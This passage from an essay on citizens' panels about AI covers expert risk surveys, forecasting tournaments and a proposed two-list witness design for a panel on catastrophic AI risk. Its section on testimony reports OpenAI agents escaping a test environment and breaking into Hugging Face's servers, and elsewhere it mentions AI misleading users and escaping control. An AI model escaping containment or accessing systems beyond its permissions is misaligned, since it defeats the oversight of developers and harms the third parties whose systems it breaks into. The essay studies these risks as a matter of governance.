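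Someone still has to decide whom to survey. If the field includes only people who develop a technology, it will probably have fewer worried members than if it also includes people who study accidents. By Goldman's argument, it also matters whether the 95 reached their answer separately, so the survey should ask specialists what they think and why.

All the Scottish witnesses disliked the format of pairing one supporter with one opponent, most of them because a complex issue has more than two sides. This objection is stronger for numerical estimates, because two witnesses from the ends of the range may leave members with no idea what most specialists think.

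There is some evidence that members can hear a fringe view without being won over by it. Scientist Rebellion's *With citizens at the wheel, heading in the right direction* says that the Dutch climate assembly involved major polluters and Clintel, a group that denies there is a climate emergency, but still made detailed recommendations that could cut emissions significantly. Scientist Rebellion campaigns for such cuts and liked the result, so it isn't a neutral judge. Most people in the Netherlands had also been hearing about climate change for decades. They would have much less to go on when judging a fringe view about a technology they had only just heard of.

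### A court for facts

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed what became known as the science court, which was meant to settle experts' disputes before anyone else had to decide what to do. A presidential advisory group planned how to test the idea in the 1970s. Scientists on each side of a dispute would state their factual claims and cross-examine each other. A panel of scientific judges, from neighbouring fields and with no stake in the outcome, would then publish what was known and how certain it was. Elected politicians would decide policy.

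This procedure is attractive for a lay panel because members would begin with one agreed statement of the facts, and the choice of witnesses would matter less. The cross-examination would also show which objections went unanswered, and the judges would understand the answers better than a novice could.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. In Cambridge, for example, a court could have asked whether there was any evidence that weakened bacteria would survive in a drain, or whether anyone had shown that they wouldn't. With very little data, the answer to both might be no, which would sound reassuring in the first case and alarming in the second, so whoever framed the question would have influenced the policy. The judges would also have to decide how much proof to require, and so would face the inductive risk that Moore describes. Roberts and colleagues, drawing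 on Mark Brown's work, argue that the public should help to assess conflicting evidence on controversial and uncertain subjects, as well as choose the values, because the two are intertwined.

Scientists at the Asilomar conference tried to deal with the science first and left little time for policy. Dworkin describes three days of technical talks, during which the chair ignored questions about policy or ruled them out of order. Participants discussed policy only for a short period on the first day and on one evening near the end. The next morning, they received a 2,500-word statement at 8:30 and had adopted it by noon. The statement lifted the moratorium on the research. This was a value judgment about how much risk other people should bear, but the conference had kept values out of most of the discussion.

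A science court would also need somebody to choose its judges, and people would argue over that choice just as they do over the choice of witnesses. Judges from fields close to the disputed one might share its biases, while those from more distant fields would be closer to novices themselves.

Such a court could still help with narrower questions. A few independent specialists could have established which deaths were included in the Fukushima figure disputed in South Korea, but not the chance of a severe accident at Shin-Kori. For a rare catastrophe, the most useful thing the court could publish might be a list of what the two sides agree on and exactly where they disagree.

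### What the earlier cases can't prove

| Panel | Who chose the speakers | Balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976 | The board ran its own hearings | Both sides argued their case at length | Yes, with extra safeguards |
| Canada, 2001 | Organisers, mostly locally | Varied by city, with little direct argument | 49 yes with conditions, 57 no or not now |
| Japan, 2012 | Organisers | Fairly mixed views, no organised advocates | Support for zero nuclear power rose to 47% |
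| South Australia, 2016 | Jurors, with three additions by organisers | Four to one against on economics, all favourable on one safety panel | Two thirds said no under any circumstances |
| South Korea, 2017 | Each side, within limits set by a committee | Equal turns | 59.5% for finishing the reactors |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | Governance committee | Experts usually took turns without debating | 149 measures, no rise in the carbon tax |
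| British climate assembly, 2020 | Organisers, with four expert leads | Advocates on carbon removal, none on nuclear power | 34% for nuclear power, 46% against |

It is hard to tell from these panels whether the way witnesses were chosen changed the verdict. The jury that voted for its witnesses gave the most hostile verdict, while panels that heard organised advocates from both sides approved a technology with conditions or by a modest majority. But the panels also differed in subject, country, the question they were asked and the time they had. In South Australia, the jurors' scepticism may have shaped the witness list rather than the other way round.

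The Canadian row alone should discourage anyone from drawing conclusions about methods, since the same method produced opposite majorities in different cities.

That variation also indicates how big a proper experiment would have to be. Researchers would assign many similar juries at random to one of two witness lists and compare the verdicts. The standard deviation between the Canadian forums was about 22 percentage points. If the juries varied as much, the experiment would need about 20 juries for each list, or roughly 800 people in juries of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect on the vote. Juries from a single region would probably vary less, so fewer might be enough. Nesta has already run 36 workshops for one experiment, so the number of groups is manageable, but giving each group several days with rival experts would cost much more.

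## Citizens' panels on artificial intelligence so far

Most citizens' panels on AI have considered how companies, employers or governments should use the technology. Some AI researchers think it could lead to human extinction, and others dismiss the idea, but no randomly selected panel appears to have heard the two sides argue and then given a verdict.

| Panel | Members | Subject | Room for catastrophic risk? |
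|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 | AI in general and a government safety summit | Yes |
| Meta forum, four countries, 2023 | 1,545 | How chatbots should behave | No |
| Stanford poll, United States, October 2025 | 254 | Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms | No |
| Industry-wide forum, United States and India, November 2025 | 503 | How people should use AI agents | Very little |
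| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | AI in society, with issues chosen by members | Yes |
| Meta forum, United States, 2026 | 319 | AI devices that people wear | No |
| Snohomish County assembly, United States, 2026 | 40 | The county's own use of AI | No |

The two panels with real scope to discuss catastrophic risk had 51 members, out of about 2,700 people in the table. Meta was involved in three of the other panels, which account for nearly 2,400 people. The table leaves out a few exercises, such as Belgium's 2024 panel and a Taiwanese poll on using AI to improve the integrity of information, which appears in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*.

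### Forty people in Lausanne

The Swiss assembly is the best documented of these panels. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a full account.

The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them, with targets for age, sex, education and political position. They set no target for how worried people were about AI, although every volunteer had answered questions about this in the questionnaire.

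The report names four speakers. On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center and one of the organisers, explained the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models, and Swiss projects. Two members of parliament, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, then discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. On the second day the speakers were Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes technical expertise in Swiss politics. The report does not say who chose the speakers, and it describes no debate about whether AI could escape human control or cause mass deaths.

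In the survey, 63% of respondents in the region said they were already very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Asked to pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy, roughly 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. The assembly's proposals match nearly all of the respondents' worries, but not this one.

| Worry | Very or extremely concerned | Closest proposal |
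|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses, such as hacking | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime |
| Telling real information from AI-generated content | 77% | A label for work made by humans |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None |
| Job losses | 59% | A tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | An independent body to check ethical compliance |

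EPFL counts 20 proposals, although the English version of its report prints only 19. They include a new federal office for AI, stronger copyright, and more money for sports clubs and theatres so that people keep meeting in person. The members came closest to addressing loss of control in their preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. They did not say which systems they meant or who should enforce the limits.

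Members chose the issues themselves, so the remit did not cause this gap. They identified eight groups of issues on the first weekend and cut them to five on the second. The report does not list the original eight, so loss of control may have been among them. Members may also have thought that Switzerland could do little about it alone, or found it hard to turn into the concrete proposals they had to write. But they had no speaker whose job was to explain why some experts fear losing control of AI, why others don't, and what a small country could do. Without an expert's help, it is much harder to write a proposal on loss of control than to propose a label for art made by humans.

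One of the proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and gives EPFL as its first example. Members may have had good reasons, since 57% of those surveyed trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. But EPFL also hosted the panel and supplied its main speaker, which may have influenced the proposal. Members rated the neutrality of EPFL's team at 9.8 out of 11, but participants can be pleased with an unbalanced set of speakers, as they were in South Korea's deliberation on spent fuel, where one side was largely missing.

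By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average, and the change was statistically significant. This measured their general opinion, and someone can become keener on AI in hospitals while growing more afraid of losing control of it. The organisers had each member's earlier answer on uncontrollable AI, but the report includes no later answer for comparison.

### A panel beside a safety summit

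In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit about "frontier" AI, the most advanced systems. The People's Panel on AI met in London the same week. Connected by Data organised the panel. KCESP, a Cambridge centre for public engagement with science, describes Connected by Data as a "campaign group". The group campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI.

Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that the Sortition Foundation, which selects people for such panels by lottery, drew 12 people from more than 490 volunteers. The selection took account of volunteers' level of experience with AI, but not how dangerous they thought it was. One of the 12 had left by the end. The Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, KCESP and a Cambridge programme on AI in science supported the panel. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023)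 calls Mozilla the "anchor funder".

The panel had to give its verdict on AI and recommend what governments, companies and others should do, so it could consider catastrophic risks. But it spent much of the week at the AI Fringe, a series of events meant to broaden the discussion beyond the Summit's focus on frontier safety. Members saw only a recording of the Summit's closing session, so they couldn't question the speakers.

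In its first bulletin, Connected by Data invited readers to volunteer as expert witnesses. At one session, panel members questioned a government official, a philanthropist, an academic and a researcher on the future of work about who should govern AI. At a "Hopes and Fears Lab" run by KCESP, they talked to scientists using AI in health, education and work, and to researchers studying truth and fairness. In their accounts of these sessions, the organisers mention no debate between someone who feared an AI catastrophe and someone who thought the fear unfounded.

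According to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023), the members wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". They had been glad to hear the Summit's comparisons with safety in aviation and nuclear power. This suggests that lay people can notice a gap in what they have been told even if they can't fill it, as does the example of the Californians who spotted unmentioned risks of gene drives.

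Two of their seven recommendations are relevant to weapons of mass destruction, though none deals with them directly. They wanted a global body to govern AI, and they wanted developers to keep something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators could examine when things went wrong. Flight recorders make aviation safer because the industry survives each crash and learns from it. A similar device could help with frequent, limited AI failures, but it would be much less useful after a catastrophe that left nobody able to investigate. Recordings of near misses might still help prevent such a catastrophe.

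### From fear to hope

Tennison and Davies report in *Let's give people power over AI* that the panel's members mostly began the week afraid and became more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023) describes a session in which ChatGPT named Boris Johnson as prime minister because its information ended in January 2022. Members were surprised, and a facilitator remarked that understanding the limits seemed to make people more hopeful.

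This lesson is useful for someone worried that a chatbot already knows everything, but it is weak evidence about catastrophe. Experts who fear a catastrophe mostly worry about later, more capable systems, and companies soon got around this limit by letting chatbots search the web. Panel members needed to hear whether other limits would last, one of the points the experts disagree about.

Tennison and Davies, who lead Connected by Data, object to stories that stress how new, complex or "frontier" AI is, because such stories make ordinary people feel unqualified to judge it. They write that "our narratives must also be hopeful rather than fearful". That is a reasonable aim for a campaign to get people involved, but a panel's organiser should not decide in advance how much fear the evidence justifies if that is the question the panel has to answer.

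The report AI Fringe published afterwards has a similar slant. Its chapter on the panel argues that governments should judge AI policy by whether it serves the public's priorities, not by whether it prevented the worst harms. For everyday AI, serving the public's priorities is the more demanding test. Where there is a risk of a rare catastrophe, a policy has to pass both tests, because a country could enjoy better schools and hospitals for twenty years and then suffer a disaster that outweighed those gains.

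### Forums with AI companies

Meta organised its 2023 forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part over a weekend. Meta chose the countries. An advisory committee checked the briefing material and provided many of the experts, who answered questions from the small groups.

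Participants discussed 38 proposals, all about how chatbots should deal with users. They considered, for example, whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a machine, whether it should be allowed to offend people, and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with it. Even experts evenly divided over human extinction would have had little reason to raise the subject while discussing these proposals.

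The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Agreement that chatbots copy biases from their training data also rose by more than 11 percentage points in those two countries, so the forum did more than promote AI. The discussions may not fully explain the more positive opinions. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys, and some people may have changed their minds after trying one.

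The industry-wide forum of 2025 was about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for their users. Stanford's partners were Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefings, and some also served as the experts. The companies had a narrower influence, through the questions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether companies should build more powerful agents.

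Participants liked agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but they became more open to these uses if the user had to approve the final action. "High-risk" here meant something like a wrong payment or bad medical advice. Requiring approval is a sensible protection against such mistakes if the user can recognise them. It would not stop someone who wanted help with an attack, and it might not stop an agent that misled its user about what it was doing.

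Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of her company's "key focus areas". *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future*, a study of citizens' juries on AI, asks whether such juries can change how companies develop the technology or merely affirm it. This forum's questions allowed the public to change the product's settings but gave them little opportunity to reject it.

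A law can also narrow a panel's agenda, as a company can. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The poll left out generative AI because the law did. Comparison groups who did not deliberate made it easier to tell what the discussions had changed. The lab and Meta also used a comparison group for the forum on wearable devices, where 319 Americans discussed data sharing and the roles of government and companies (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

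### Local government and an assembly of stakeholders

In 2026 Snohomish County, Washington, asked 40 randomly selected residents how its own departments should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes three weekends on subjects such as bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres. Members spent more than 1,000 hours on it in total, about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. It would have made little sense to ask them about human extinction, because the panel was advising on decisions a county can make, such as whether its staff may use a chatbot.

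The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange was a one-day "stakeholder assembly", not a citizens' jury. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI* dates it to March 2026. The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The organisers did not choose them by lottery to represent the population, so their agreement is evidence of what people with an interest in the subject could accept.

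Participants discussed skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The event's report, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, calls for a standing citizens' assembly on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee made a similar recommendation in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a 2026 essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly on how fast the most powerful systems should advance.

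### People who came to hear about the danger

Two groups set out to discuss the risks of AI, but neither was a cross-section of the public. Project Save the World, a campaign group, held an "AI Risk Inquiry" over five weeks from October 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers it as an example of how citizens' assemblies work, but its participants were members who had volunteered. Their agreed recommendations, in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, begin with the energy and water that data centres use, rather than with extinction, and then turn to unemployment.

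The other was a public event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

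This shows how opinion on the catastrophe itself moved, which the lay panels did not measure. But the audience members had chosen to attend and were already very worried. Their opinions might also have moved the other way after an evening built around a sceptic's book.

The share of participants who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% already has ample reason to make reducing it a priority, so raising the estimate to 70% can't add much. A change of similar strength might alter the advice of people who start at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but nobody has tested that with a lay panel.

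### Warmer opinions and missing arguments

Participants' opinion of AI improved in the Swiss assembly, the People's Panel, Meta's 2023 forum and Nesta's workshops on public services. At the Harvard event, participants became more afraid of it. In nearly every case, participants moved towards the organisers' outlook, possibly because the organisers' choice of material swayed them. But they could also have learned true things about different subjects, since AI can be useful in a hospital today and still be dangerous in a more powerful form later. These exercises can't show which explanation is right, because none gave similar groups opposing accounts of the same risk.

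The panels provide some evidence of what the public wants from everyday AI. Groups in several countries wanted to know when they were dealing with a machine, and wanted people to keep control of important decisions. Some of these wishes would also matter in a catastrophe. For instance, the Swiss call for limits on autonomous decisions would affect a system that might escape control as well as one that refuses loans.

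The panels' lack of recommendations about catastrophe does not show that informed citizens consider it unlikely. In the company forums and in Snohomish County, the subject was off the agenda. In Switzerland and London it was allowed, but members had no witnesses with opposing views to explain it. British climate assembly members gave little attention to extreme warming after speakers had concentrated on the likely effects of climate change.

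These panels also do not show that citizens would panic if they heard the worst estimates. The Swiss members came from a region where most of those surveyed feared uncontrollable AI, yet they wrote moderate proposals about training, labels and audits. They did not, however, hear an expert defend a high probability of disaster or another explain why it was wrong.

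## How a panel on catastrophic AI risk could be run

A panel on whether AI could kill a large part of humanity can learn plenty from how panels on other technologies were run. But AI specialists' views are unusually far apart, and much of the evidence belongs to the companies whose work the panel would judge.

### How far apart the experts are

Four surveys give an idea of the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their recent answers on catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked an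 open question instead of requesting a probability. Kestin and Soares cite a fourth survey, from 2023.

| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | Expert forecasters | Will AI kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100? | Median 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Late 2025 | 272 experts | Will AI's dangerous capabilities cause catastrophic harm by late 2030? | Mean 21.5% |
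| Summer 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Will AI cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

Some of these differences come from the questions. The 21.5% was for a catastrophe as Saeri and colleagues defined it, which included a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The forecasters' answer for 2030 was only 1% even with rapid progress, but they were considering the deaths of about 800 million people. When they considered an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, their median answer was 62%. A lay panel that heard "21.5%" and "1%" without the definitions would see a twentyfold disagreement that might not exist.

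Averages also hide disagreement. In the 2023 survey, the mean was three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Saeri and colleagues report an average of 21.5%, with a range of 16.9% to 26.4%, but this range describes the uncertainty in the average, and individual experts may have been much further apart.

A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud that is already happening, so the 3% result does not show that researchers think extinction is very unlikely. The analysis also covered only about 4% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues had invited. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. An organiser could make the field look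 calm or alarmed by presenting only one of these surveys.

A panel needs experts' probability estimates, the reasons for them, and a clear warning about how little data they rest on. If it heard only words, it would be worse off, since one witness might say "unlikely" and mean 1 in 10 while another meant 1 in 100,000. O'Donovan and colleagues, however, think that asking experts for probabilities hides the uncertainty and diversity of their views. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. The figures are only beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues say of their own.

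### Months of argument, little movement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people discussed threats to humanity from June to October. They included specialists in those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers offered participants money for persuading others. The median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

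Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

Other explanations are less flattering to the tournament itself. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers and participants point out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, and that written comments were a poor way to argue about something so complicated. About 42% of the specialists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously.

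The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023, giving 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics eight weeks, background reading and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two medians still differed by a factor of about 170.

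Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they had not simply misunderstood each other. Both also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about four other things:

- how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI;
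- how well society would respond to the danger.

The two groups also had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

A lay panel with a few days should not expect to settle this disagreement, but it can learn to state both cases, as the participants did. The four disagreements would make a good agenda for questioning witnesses. Lay members have no published opinion to defend, so their estimates may move more than the specialists' did. But people who had studied the arguments for 80 hours hardly changed their estimates, so a member who goes from 1% to 30% in a weekend may have been swayed more by a speaker's skill than by the arguments.

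Track records, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence, do not show which side is more reliable either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions that had come due by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. Those underestimates are a modest reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously, but they are little help in judging whether rapid progress would be deadly.

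### Who can testify freely?

A panel on AI would need test results and incident records from companies that compete with each other, whereas the Cambridge board of 1976 could ask two universities for their laboratory plans. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a detailed report in August. A lay panel could learn a lot from such a report, but outsiders depend on the company to give investigators access.

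They also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three feared that the affair had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

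A panel's organisers could not determine who was right, but they would have to plan for witnesses being reluctant to testify. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, an employee elsewhere might hesitate without knowing which facts count as sensitive. Organisers should therefore ask each company for written permission that lists what its witness may not discuss, and give the list to the panel. They should also tell the panel if a company refuses. Former employees can fill some of the gaps, though their knowledge goes out of date and some may have a grievance.

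A witness's employer does not reliably predict their opinion. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Like the Cambridge scientists' pause, their request is good evidence that insiders take the danger seriously but weak evidence of how likely the danger is.

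Nobody has an accident record from which to calculate that likelihood. Escapes like the one in July are useful near misses, but the worst fears concern more capable systems, including AI that designs its own successors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how that would turn out.

Evidence also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 forecasters had to predict when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Their survey closed on 10 June, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as restricting a release, because the models were already public, but a panel relying on a briefing from the week before would not have known about it.

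### What should such a panel decide?

In the August 2026 essay *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear. They can also judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They should not diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis requires speed and specialised knowledge and might expose dangerous information. For emergencies, which fall in between, Xiyue would have an assembly agree in advance on the limits within which officials may act.

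This division is sensible, but a panel that decided only how much risk was acceptable would leave most of the problem unsolved. Suppose it accepted a 1 in 500 (0.2%) chance of catastrophe. The worried group's estimate of 20% is far above that limit and the sceptics' 0.12% is below it, so the limit can't be applied until somebody decides whose estimate counts, or who has to prove what. Those decisions depend partly on which mistake would be worse, so the panel should help make them.

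Other proposals give citizens a larger role. Connected by Data set out five options for global deliberation, ranging from public reviews of AI summits and scientific reports to an independent global assembly. Landemore and Tang also propose a global assembly. The French climate convention showed that lay people can write detailed policy, but that technical and legal advisers gain influence as the detail increases. A reasonable compromise is for a panel to set the conditions and the burden of proof, and for specialists to design the tests.

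O'Donovan and colleagues would rather have policymakers and researchers work on harms that already concern the public than speculate about future ones. A witness should present this view to the panel. But the view is a weak reason for never holding the panel, because governments will decide how companies may train more capable systems whether or not anyone asks the public.

There are three more practical objections.

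Speed is the most obvious problem. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) supports citizens' assemblies but concedes that they are slow and expensive. Advice about a particular AI model could be useless by the time a panel delivered it. A rule such as "outside evaluators must test a system before the company makes it more powerful" would stay useful longer, especially if the panel set a date for reviewing it.

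Capture is harder to prevent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". A government that believes this might write the panel's question so that it excludes a pause, and a campaign group might exclude continued development. Organisers could reduce this risk by taking money from several funders with opposing interests and by publishing a record of who proposed, approved and rejected each witness, which few panels have kept.

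Critics who doubt the members' competence have some evidence. Both groups in the 2022 tournament predicted near-term events much better than educated members of the public did, so a panel's own estimate of the probability of extinction would be a poor forecast, and no government should use it as one. But the members could still be competent to say what they would require of a company while the forecasters disagree.

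### A worked example

Suppose a government asks a panel, "What conditions, if any, should a company have to meet before it trains an AI system more capable than any now in use?" Members could answer that existing law is enough, list conditions, or say that nobody should train such a system for now. Anyone choosing the last answer would have to say what would change their mind. That would make the answers easier to compare than in Canada, where some votes for "yes, with conditions" were hard to distinguish from "not now".

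Asking about conditions helps because people who disagree about the risk can sometimes still agree on a precaution. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and a safety test would remove a tenth of the risk but delay AI's medical benefits by a year, leading to a million deaths. On average, the test would prevent more deaths than it causes if the risk is above 1.25%. The worried group, who put the risk at 20%, should therefore support the test, while the sceptics, who put it at 0.12%, should not. If the delay were only a month, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, and both groups should support the test.

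The government recruits 200 people by lottery and divides them into eight panels of 25, which meet separately over three weekends. Quotas cover age, sex, education, region and how worried people already are about AI, much as South Korea used a quota for existing opinions. Without a quota for worry, the panels might fill with people like the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed.

Each panel hears eleven witnesses.

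| Witness | Task |
|---|---|
| Neutral explainer | Describe the range of expert opinion and the reasons for it |
| AI researcher with a high estimate | Defend it under questioning |
| AI researcher with a low estimate | Defend it under questioning |
| Superforecaster | Explain how to judge events that have never happened |
| Independent evaluator | Report what tests and incidents have revealed |
| Current company employee | Describe existing safeguards and what new ones would cost |
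| Former company employee | Describe what outsiders do not see |
| Supporter of a long delay | Make the case for waiting |
| Specialist in international competition | Explain what rivals might do in the meantime |
| Economist or doctor | Estimate what people would lose through delay |
| Researcher on present-day harms | Argue that other risks should come first |

The supporter of delay might come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The economist or doctor could start from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which lists ten more years of life expectancy among the possible gains. Unlike the speakers at the British climate assembly, all the witnesses would have to discuss unlikely outcomes, good and bad.

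The neutral explainer speaks first, because conflicting estimates can otherwise cost all the experts credibility, and says roughly how many specialists hold each view.

The two AI researchers and the superforecaster then discuss the four disagreements from the 2023 exercise one at a time, answering each other directly instead of taking turns as most experts did at the French convention. Every session has someone on each side, to avoid a panel as lopsided as South Australia's on economics. Members may ask follow-up questions.

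To guard against the recency effect, the organisers have the researcher with the high estimate speak first in half the panels and second in the others, and they allow no straw polls between speakers. At the end of the first weekend, members choose topics on which they want more evidence, under rules for adding witnesses that the organisers have already published. The other witnesses speak on the second weekend. On the third, members review all the evidence and deliberate without witnesses.

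Before speaking, each witness gives the panel a single page containing:

- a probability for the same defined catastrophe by the same date, with slow and with rapid progress;
- the main reasons for it;
- what evidence would double or halve it;
- who pays the witness.

The page gives each probability both as a percentage and as "1 in" a number. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. If a panel used only one format, its answers could reflect that format rather than the members' views. The question about evidence is useful because the sceptics in 2023 said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views. Members could ask a sceptical witness whether the Hugging Face escape had done so, and ask a worried witness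 what result would be reassuring.

Members also privately write down their own estimates, with reasons, and vote on the remit question by secret ballot, both before the briefing papers arrive and again at the end. Canada's forums lacked a full set of initial views, and the polls in South Korea and Japan lacked estimates of how likely an accident was. After the final vote, each member says whether they would vote the same way if the risk were 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If nearly everyone would vote the same way at all three levels, they are probably not taking probability into account.

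### Two witness lists

With eight panels, the organisers can test whether the choice of witnesses determines the verdict. They use two witness lists that cover the same eleven roles. An oversight group chooses list A. For list B, the rival camps nominate their own witnesses, and a university with no role in the oversight group fills the neutral posts. The organisers randomly assign four panels to each list and give all eight the same briefing papers.

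Suppose these are the shares of members who want strict conditions or a halt.

| List | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 60% | 72% | 76% | 65% |
| B | 24% | 36% | 40% | 48% | 37% |

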